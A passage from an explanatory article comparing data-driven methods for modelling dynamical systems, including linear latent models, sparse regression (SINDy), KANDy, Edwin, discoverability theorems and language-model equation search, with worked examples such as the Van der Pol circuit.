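The training method also affected the eigenvalues of the largest models. Training on residuals gave eigenvalues clustered where the test found small residuals. When the models were trained on the latent error, some eigenvalues lay where every available observable had a large residual, so they could not belong to real modes. Sakata and colleagues had to modify the matrices of the models trained on the latent error before forecasting, because the forecasts otherwise grew without limit. Small residuals did not guarantee good forecasts. For Lorenz-96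 and Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, the predicted patterns were distorted after 0.6 Lyapunov times even though the eigenvalues passed the test.

The Duke group could run this test on its existing models, since the test needs only the encoder, the eigenvalues and the recordings. The results could help show whether the extra modes of the four-variable pendulum model are false or merely redundant, because redundant modes should have small residuals.

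### Keeping chaotic forecasts within bounds

For some purposes, keeping a forecast physically possible matters more than following the exact trajectory. *New approach enables physically consistent AI models of chaotic systems* (Chandler, 2026) describes a method by Sunbochen Tang, Navid Azizan and Themistoklis Sapsis of MIT that guarantees forecasts stay possible. Their models learn an energy-like quantity and a boundary. The quantity must fall whenever the state is outside the boundary, but inside it the motion can be chaotic.

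Lorenz-96 shows how such a boundary arises. Only friction and forcing can change its energy, which is half the sum of the squares of its 40 variables. With F = 8, friction removes energy faster than forcing can add it once the distance from the origin, the square root of the sum of squares, exceeds 8√40, or about 50.6. Every trajectory that starts farther out therefore moves inwards, and none that starts inside can leave. The MIT method learns this kind of boundary from data.

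The Duke penalty on growing modes has a similar purpose to the MIT constraint, but it discourages those modes without ruling them out. The MIT constraint is built into the model, so it holds regardless of training. One could constrain a linear model just as strictly by allowing only eigenvalues with negative real parts. Its latent variables would then stay bounded, but they would all decay to zero, and the forecast would settle to a single state.

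The MIT models avoid this by remaining nonlinear, so they have no single set of eigenvalues for the whole motion. They guarantee only that the forecast stays within bounds. After a few Lyapunov times, the forecast can be on the wrong part of the attractor, so the models are mainly useful for long-term statistics, such as how often a turbulent flow reaches extreme speeds.

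## Whether the result is an equation a scientist can read

The Duke models forecast well when the motion is not chaotic, and their eigenvalues have a clear meaning. Beyond that, some parts of the model are easier for a scientist to read than others. The matrix G is small, and textbook methods can analyse it completely. The latent variables are whatever functions of the measurements made training succeed, so they need not match energy, momentum or any other physical quantity. The encoder and decoder are neural networks, with no formula a person could usefully write out.

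### What one can write down about the Van der Pol circuit

With v for the rate of change of x, the Van der Pol circuit obeys

x' = v

v' = ν(1 − x²)v − x

Moore and colleagues do not give their value of ν, so take ν = 1. The circuit then completes a cycle every 6.66 units of time, which is a frequency of 0.943, and small deviations from the cycle shrink at an average rate of 1.06. In suitable coordinates, an accurate model with three latent variables is therefore

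a' = −0.943b

b' = 0.943a

c' = −1.06c

A researcher who had only recordings of the circuit could train a Duke model and write down three equations close to these. (The preprint prints no entries of G for any system.) The equations would show that the circuit settles into a repeating motion, how long each repetition takes, and that about 65 percent of a small disturbance disappears per unit of time.

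The researcher could not write x as a formula in a, b and c. A formula for a, b and c in terms of x and v would be unwieldy, because the encoder's window holds 20 measurements of each, or 40 inputs. The three equations also leave out the term ν(1 − x²)v, which keeps the circuit oscillating.

A second oscillator makes the gap concrete. Suppose that a point circles the origin at a steady rate of 0.943 and that its distance r from the origin obeys

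r' = 0.53r(1 − r²)

Setting w = 1/r² − 1, as in the earlier limit-cycle example, gives w' = −1.06w. This oscillator has exactly the same three linear equations as the circuit, so everything that distinguishes the two systems is in the encoder and decoder. The oscillator's limit cycle is a circle, which it follows at constant speed, while the circuit follows a lopsided loop at a varying speed.

The original formula is also more useful when someone changes the circuit. Setting ν = 0 turns it into the equation for a frictionless spring, which has no limit cycle, so an engineer can see that the cycle depends on the nonlinear resistance. A Duke model trained at ν = 1 has no ν to adjust, so modeling a different circuit requires new recordings and training.

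### The case for a compact linear model

In the announcement by Duke Pratt School of Engineering, Chen says that "what stands out is not just the accuracy, but the interpretability", referring to the link between small linear models and existing theory. Moore compares finding a system's attractors to finding "the landmarks of a new landscape", after which the rest becomes easier to understand.

The Van der Pol circuit is a poor example for this argument because its equation is short and has been known for about a century. The team intends the method for systems without a convenient equation, such as the laboratory's magnetic pendulum. A formula for the pendulum would have to describe the forces between several magnets and the friction in the apparatus, and it might be long even if someone found it. Without the Duke model, scientists may realistically have no equation for the pendulum.

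The main objection is that the method only moves the complexity into the encoder. In *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy*, Chung, Mohan and colleagues (2026) make a version of this objection to neural networks in general. They write that even when such a network yields explicit equations for its latent variables, someone still has to work out what the variables mean.

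An extreme case shows how serious the objection is. Suppose we take a single recording of any system and let the only latent variable be the time since the recording began. Its equation is t' = 1, and the decoder is a lookup table that returns the measurement made at time t. The equation is very simple, but it contains no information about the system. The Duke models are not lookup tables, because they forecast runs that were not in their training data. Those forecasts, rather than the simplicity of G, give a reason to think the models have captured something real.

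The objection doesn't affect prediction, since a researcher can run an encoder without being able to read it. It doesn't affect the search for attractors either. In the circuit's model, a researcher can set c to zero, move a and b around their circle and pass each point to the decoder, which converts the points into a limit cycle in units of x and v. The researcher can then plot this cycle over a recorded one to see whether they agree.

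The linear models are only partly useful for comparing systems. Two models with similar eigenvalues have similar frequencies and rates of decay, and finding this similarity between systems from different fields can be a real discovery. But the circular oscillator shows that different mechanisms can produce similar eigenvalues. Explaining the mechanism and predicting the effect of a changed component require something closer to the original formula.

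### Finding the circuit's formula by sparse regression

Other methods look for that formula directly. The best known is sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, or SINDy, which Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz introduced in 2016. The user lists candidate terms, and a regression finds a short weighted sum of them that matches the measured rates of change.

For the Van der Pol circuit, a natural library contains every product of x and v up to the third degree:

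1, x, v, x², xv, v², x³, x²v, xv², v³

Each of the two equations has ten candidate terms, so there are 20 weights to find. The true equations at ν = 1 use only four terms: v in the first, and −x, v and −x²v in the second.

If someone already knew that the second equation had the form v' = αx + βv + γx²v, three exact measurements would be enough to find the weights α, β and γ.

- At x = 2 and v = 0, the circuit has v' = −2, so α = −1.
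- At x = 0 and v = 1, it has v' = 1, so β = 1.
- At x = 1 and v = 1, it has v' = −1, so γ = −1.

Normally nobody knows which terms belong, so the program fits all ten to many measurements at once. Noise then gives small weights to terms that don't belong. Suppose the fit gives x a weight of −1.02, v a weight of 0.97 and x²v a weight of −0.96, while the other seven weights lie between −0.04 and 0.04. The program sets every weight with an absolute value below some threshold, say 0.1, to zero and fits the remaining terms again. It repeats this until no more terms drop out. The remaining terms form the Van der Pol equation, with slightly inaccurate weights.

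The threshold matters a great deal, because too high a value removes real terms and too low a value keeps false ones. Chung and colleagues choose it automatically by trying many thresholds and picking the model with the lowest score:

score = n·log(error × k)

Here n is the number of measurements, k is the number of terms, and the error is the mean squared error. By this rule, a fifth term is worth adding only if it reduces the error by more than 20 percent. In tests on several simulated systems, with various noise levels and recording lengths, the rule consistently selected the correct equations.

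Noise in the estimated rates of change is another difficulty. Chung and colleagues avoid estimating these rates by multiplying both sides of the equation by a known smooth function and integrating over time. Integration by parts then moves the derivative from the noisy data to the smooth function, whose derivative is known exactly.

No choice of threshold helps if the library lacks the right term. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven discovery of governing differential equations across physical systems*, a review of the field, identify this as a basic limit of all methods with a fixed library. In the circuit's case the failure is easy to miss. Suppose that the library stops at second-degree terms and the recordings cover whole cycles of the settled motion. The missing part of the equation, (1 − x²)v, averages to zero over a cycle when multiplied by any term in this library. Least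 squares therefore finds nothing that resembles it and returns

v' = −x

This equation is short and readable, but it is wrong. It describes a frictionless spring, which has a period of 6.28 instead of 6.66 and no limit cycle.

A polynomial library would suit only some of the Duke group's simulated systems, such as Van der Pol, Duffing and Lorenz-96, whose equations are polynomials. The library for Lorenz-96 would be large, because 40 variables give 861 terms up to the second degree, of which each equation uses four. The pendulum's equation contains a sine, the nerve cell's contain exponentials and the interacting magnets' contain a fractional power, so a user would have to guess these functions in advance.

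Symbolic regression doesn't use a fixed list of terms. It builds formulas from variables and basic operations such as addition, multiplication and sine, so in principle it can discover any of these terms. But the number of possible formulas grows very quickly with their length. Chung and colleagues found that their regression was about a thousand to ten thousand times faster on the systems they tested than PySR, a widely used symbolic regression program.

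### KANDy: learning the shape of each term

*KANDy* (Slote, Fish and Bollt, 2026), from Clarkson University, is a compromise between a fixed list and an open search. It replaces the weights in SINDy's regression with adjustable curves taken from Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, in which each connection applies a learned function of one variable instead of multiplying by a number.

Their main illustration is the Lorenz system:

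x' = σ(y − x)

y' = x(ρ − z) − y

z' = xy − βz

The network has no hidden layers. It predicts each rate of change as a sum of five curves, one for each of the inputs x, y, z, xy and xz. After training, a program tries to match each curve with a formula from a list, scoring formulas by how closely they fit, minus a penalty for complexity. If no formula fits well, it sets the curve to zero. For the Lorenz system, the remaining curves should be straight lines whose slopes are the coefficients of the equations.

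The user has to supply the products xy and xz, because no sum of separate curves in x, y and z can produce them. Extra layers can create a single product, for instance through the identity

xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²]

Slote and colleagues prove that a deep network with three units per layer and polynomial curves cannot produce both products in the Lorenz equations. They therefore prefer a shallow network with well-chosen inputs.

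The curves help most with terms that have no short polynomial form. Ecologists, for example, often use the expression ax/(1 + bx) to describe how much a predator eats, which levels off when prey is abundant. SINDy with a polynomial library would need infinitely many terms to express it exactly, but one adjustable curve can take that shape. To turn the curve into a formula, the program still needs a suitable expression on its list. KANDy needs less prior knowledge than SINDy, but it still needs some. For the Van der Pol circuit, the user would have to think to supply x²v.

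Slote and colleagues tested KANDy on the Lorenz system, the Hénon map (a chaotic system that advances in steps), the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and the inviscid Burgers equation, in which waves steepen into shocks. They report that it captured the full formulas of the systems they studied. Clarkson University's *Clarkson Researchers Develop AI Tool That Finds the Equations Behind Complex Systems* (July 2026) adds that KANDy can succeed where existing methods fail. All four test systems have known equations, so the answers are easy to check, but helpful inputs are also easy to choose. A laboratory system with no known equation would be a harder test.

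A related method, *Deep-Koopman-KANDy* (2026), uses the same kind of network to find a dictionary of observables for neural Koopman models. A readable dictionary would supply the part the Duke models lack.

### Edwin: latent variables with a physical meaning

Chung and colleagues keep latent variables but require formulas on both sides of them. Their method, Edwin, works on data that describe how something is distributed, such as the share of particles at each position. It approximates the share p at position x and time t as

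p(x, t) ∝ exp(−Z(t)·Y(x))

The latent variable Z changes over time, and Y depends only on position. More complicated systems need several such pairs. Edwin then uses sparse regression twice, to find a formula for the rate of change of Z and a formula for Y in terms of x. The second formula connects the latent variable to something researchers can measure.

The simplest test was a simulated cloud of particles spreading randomly in two dimensions. Edwin found

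Y = 3.21x₁² + 3.35x₂²

Z' ∝ −Z²

The first line makes p a bell curve, with Z inversely proportional to its variance. The second has the solution Z ∝ 1/t, so the variance grows in proportion to time. Together they are the standard law of diffusion. The two numbers in the first line should be equal because the particles spread equally in all directions, and they differ by only 4 percent despite noisy data.

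In a second test, 70 simulated particles stuck together in clusters. A full description takes 70 coupled equations, one for each possible cluster size, but Edwin reduced these to one. The equation for Z was the same as before, and Y was proportional to the number of particles in a cluster. The share of clusters with k particles is then proportional to e^(−Zk), and the typical cluster grows roughly in proportion to time.

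The third test comes closest to the Duke method. Chung and colleagues simulated two populations of nerve cells whose firing followed hidden linear systems of two variables. The regression correctly returned linear equations even though Edwin's library also contained nonlinear terms, whereas the Duke method imposes linearity from the start. For the first population, the regression found eigenvalues of ±0.9488i, against true values of ±0.9487i. For the second, it found −0.1577 ± 0.7026i, against −0.1576 ± 0.7048i.

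A fourth simulation, of particles that drift randomly while a force pulls them back, gave a bell curve that settles to a fixed mean and variance. The group also applied Edwin to microscope recordings of clumping particles made of RNA and fatty molecules, for which nobody knows the true equations.

To test whether the variables depended on chance, the group restarted the program ten times on each simulated system with different random values. The equations hardly changed. The group repeated the test with a SINDy autoencoder, which combines a neural encoder and decoder with sparse regression on the latent variables. Its equations differed substantially from run to run. Edwin and the autoencoders, including a Koopman autoencoder, reconstructed the data about equally well. Using readable variables therefore sacrificed little accuracy in these tests, although the group did not tune the neural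 networks.

Moore and colleagues could run the same restart test on the eigenvalues of G, which should agree from run to run.

Edwin could not be used on most of the Duke group's problems as they stand. It requires non-negative data that add up to a fixed total at each moment, and a pendulum's angle and velocity are often negative. It also requires a known quantity, such as position or cluster size, that can be related to the latent variables.

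### When recordings determine an equation at all

A readable formula can fit the data perfectly and still be wrong. Lou and colleagues call equation discovery "highly ill-posed" because different equations can produce motions that look identical over a limited time, especially when the data are noisy.

The earlier limit-cycle example has this problem even without noise. Written out, its two equations contain eight terms:

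x₁' = x₁ − x₂ − x₁³ − x₁x₂²

x₂' = x₁ + x₂ − x₁²x₂ − x₂³

Once the system has settled on the circle of radius 1, it moves exactly as if it obeyed x₁' = −x₂ and x₂' = x₁. A sparse regression fitted only to this settled motion would select the two-term version, because it fits equally well and is shorter. Only recordings that start away from the circle can show that the motion returns to it.

Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025), in *When Is a System Discoverable from Data?*, call a system discoverable from a set of recordings if only one equation, within a chosen class of functions, fits them exactly. Whether a system is discoverable depends on how much of the state space the motion covers. If two candidate equations fit the same recording, they agree at every recorded state. The equation is unique if this forces them to agree everywhere.

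Systems with a conserved quantity fail this test. Take a frictionless pendulum with energy E = ω²/2 − 9.81 cos θ and record one swing, whose energy is E₀. Now add a term to the equation of motion:

dω/dt = −9.81 sin θ + k(E − E₀)ω

Throughout the recorded swing E equals E₀, so the extra term is zero and every value of k fits. But if k is negative, wider swings shrink and narrower ones grow, so the recorded swing is a limit cycle like that of a pendulum clock. Even a perfect, endless recording of one swing is not enough to tell the clock from the frictionless pendulum. Recording more swings does not solve this problem in principle, because a term with the factor (E − E₁)(E − E₂)… is zero on all of them.

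Chaotic systems are at the other extreme, because a single trajectory can pass through much of the state space. The attractor of the Lorenz system has a fractal dimension of about 2.06 in a three-dimensional space. An analytic function, meaning one with a convergent power series around every point, cannot be zero on a set of dimension greater than 2 without being zero everywhere. Shumaylov and colleagues use this fact to prove that one trajectory on the attractor is enough to distinguish the Lorenz equations from all other analytic equations.

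Their subtitle, *Discovery Requires Chaos*, overstates the result. In one of their own examples, a simple system spirals into a resting point, and a single trajectory still determines its equation. The spiral crosses every straight line through the resting point infinitely often, and an analytic function that is zero at all those crossings must be zero on the whole line. Friction can therefore make a system discoverable without chaos, if the recording has no noise.

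In simulations of Lorenz-96, Shumaylov and colleagues found that learned models failed on states unlike their training data when the forcing was weak, and began to succeed just as the system became chaotic. For linear models, the ranking of systems is nearly the reverse. The Duke method did better on the periodic version of Lorenz-96 than on the chaotic one, which has no finite set of frequencies for a small matrix to capture.

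These theorems concern one trajectory or a few, while the Duke group trained on hundreds of runs per system from varied starting states. Varying the starting state is another way to cover the state space, and it probably matters more for their systems than chaos does. The theorems still imply a risk for models without a formula. If several equations fit the recordings, a network can also fit them perfectly and be wrong about states that don't appear in the recordings.

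Prior knowledge can make up for missing data. If researchers know that energy is conserved, they can exclude every candidate equation that violates conservation, and sometimes only one remains. SINDy also narrows the candidates by favoring equations with few terms, but this assumes that the true equation has few terms, and on the limit cycle above it would have produced the wrong equation.

### Building models with language models

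Language models bring in another kind of prior knowledge, drawn from what people have written about a subject. Anthropic's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (2026) presents a three-step plan from Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl, researchers with grants from the company's AI for Science programme. The steps are to constrain, build and interpret models. For the Van der Pol circuit, this could mean finding which values of ν agree with the recordings, proposing the equation itself, and working out what its terms imply about the circuit.

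Lou and colleagues list several programs that use language models to search for equations, including LLM-SR, in which the language model writes a candidate equation as a short piece of code with its constants left blank. An ordinary optimiser fits the constants to the data, and the best candidates go into the next prompt as examples to improve on. A user can also describe the system in words. If the user writes that x is a voltage in a circuit with a vacuum tube, the language model could suggest a nonlinear resistance before it is given any measurements.

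The Duke method fixes the form of its equation of motion in advance and gives its encoder only numbers, so everything specific to the system has to come from the recordings. A language model instead proposes the form of the equation, in symbols that a scientist can question one by one.

The Van der Pol equation appears in many textbooks, so a language model that returns it may have recalled it rather than inferred it from the data. A previously unreported equation is better evidence of inference. Lou and colleagues cite an example from EqGPT, a generative model that builds equations for quantities that vary in space and time. EqGPT used experimental data to find such an equation for steep water waves that are about to break.

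The approaches ask for different things and leave different things to check:

| Approach | Data needed | Output | What a scientist can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke method | Many recordings from varied starting states | A small matrix and two neural networks | Eigenvalues, attractors and forecasts of new runs |
| SINDy | The full state, and a library that contains the right terms | A short formula in measured variables | Every term, and predictions for changed conditions |
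| KANDy | The full state, and any products the equation needs | A formula built from learned curves | How well each curve matches its formula |
| Edwin | Distributions over time, and a known quantity such as position | Formulas for the latent variables and for their link to that quantity | Both formulas, and whether restarts agree |
| Language models | Measurements, usually with a description of the system | A formula or a short program | Every term against the known mechanism, and forecasts of new data |
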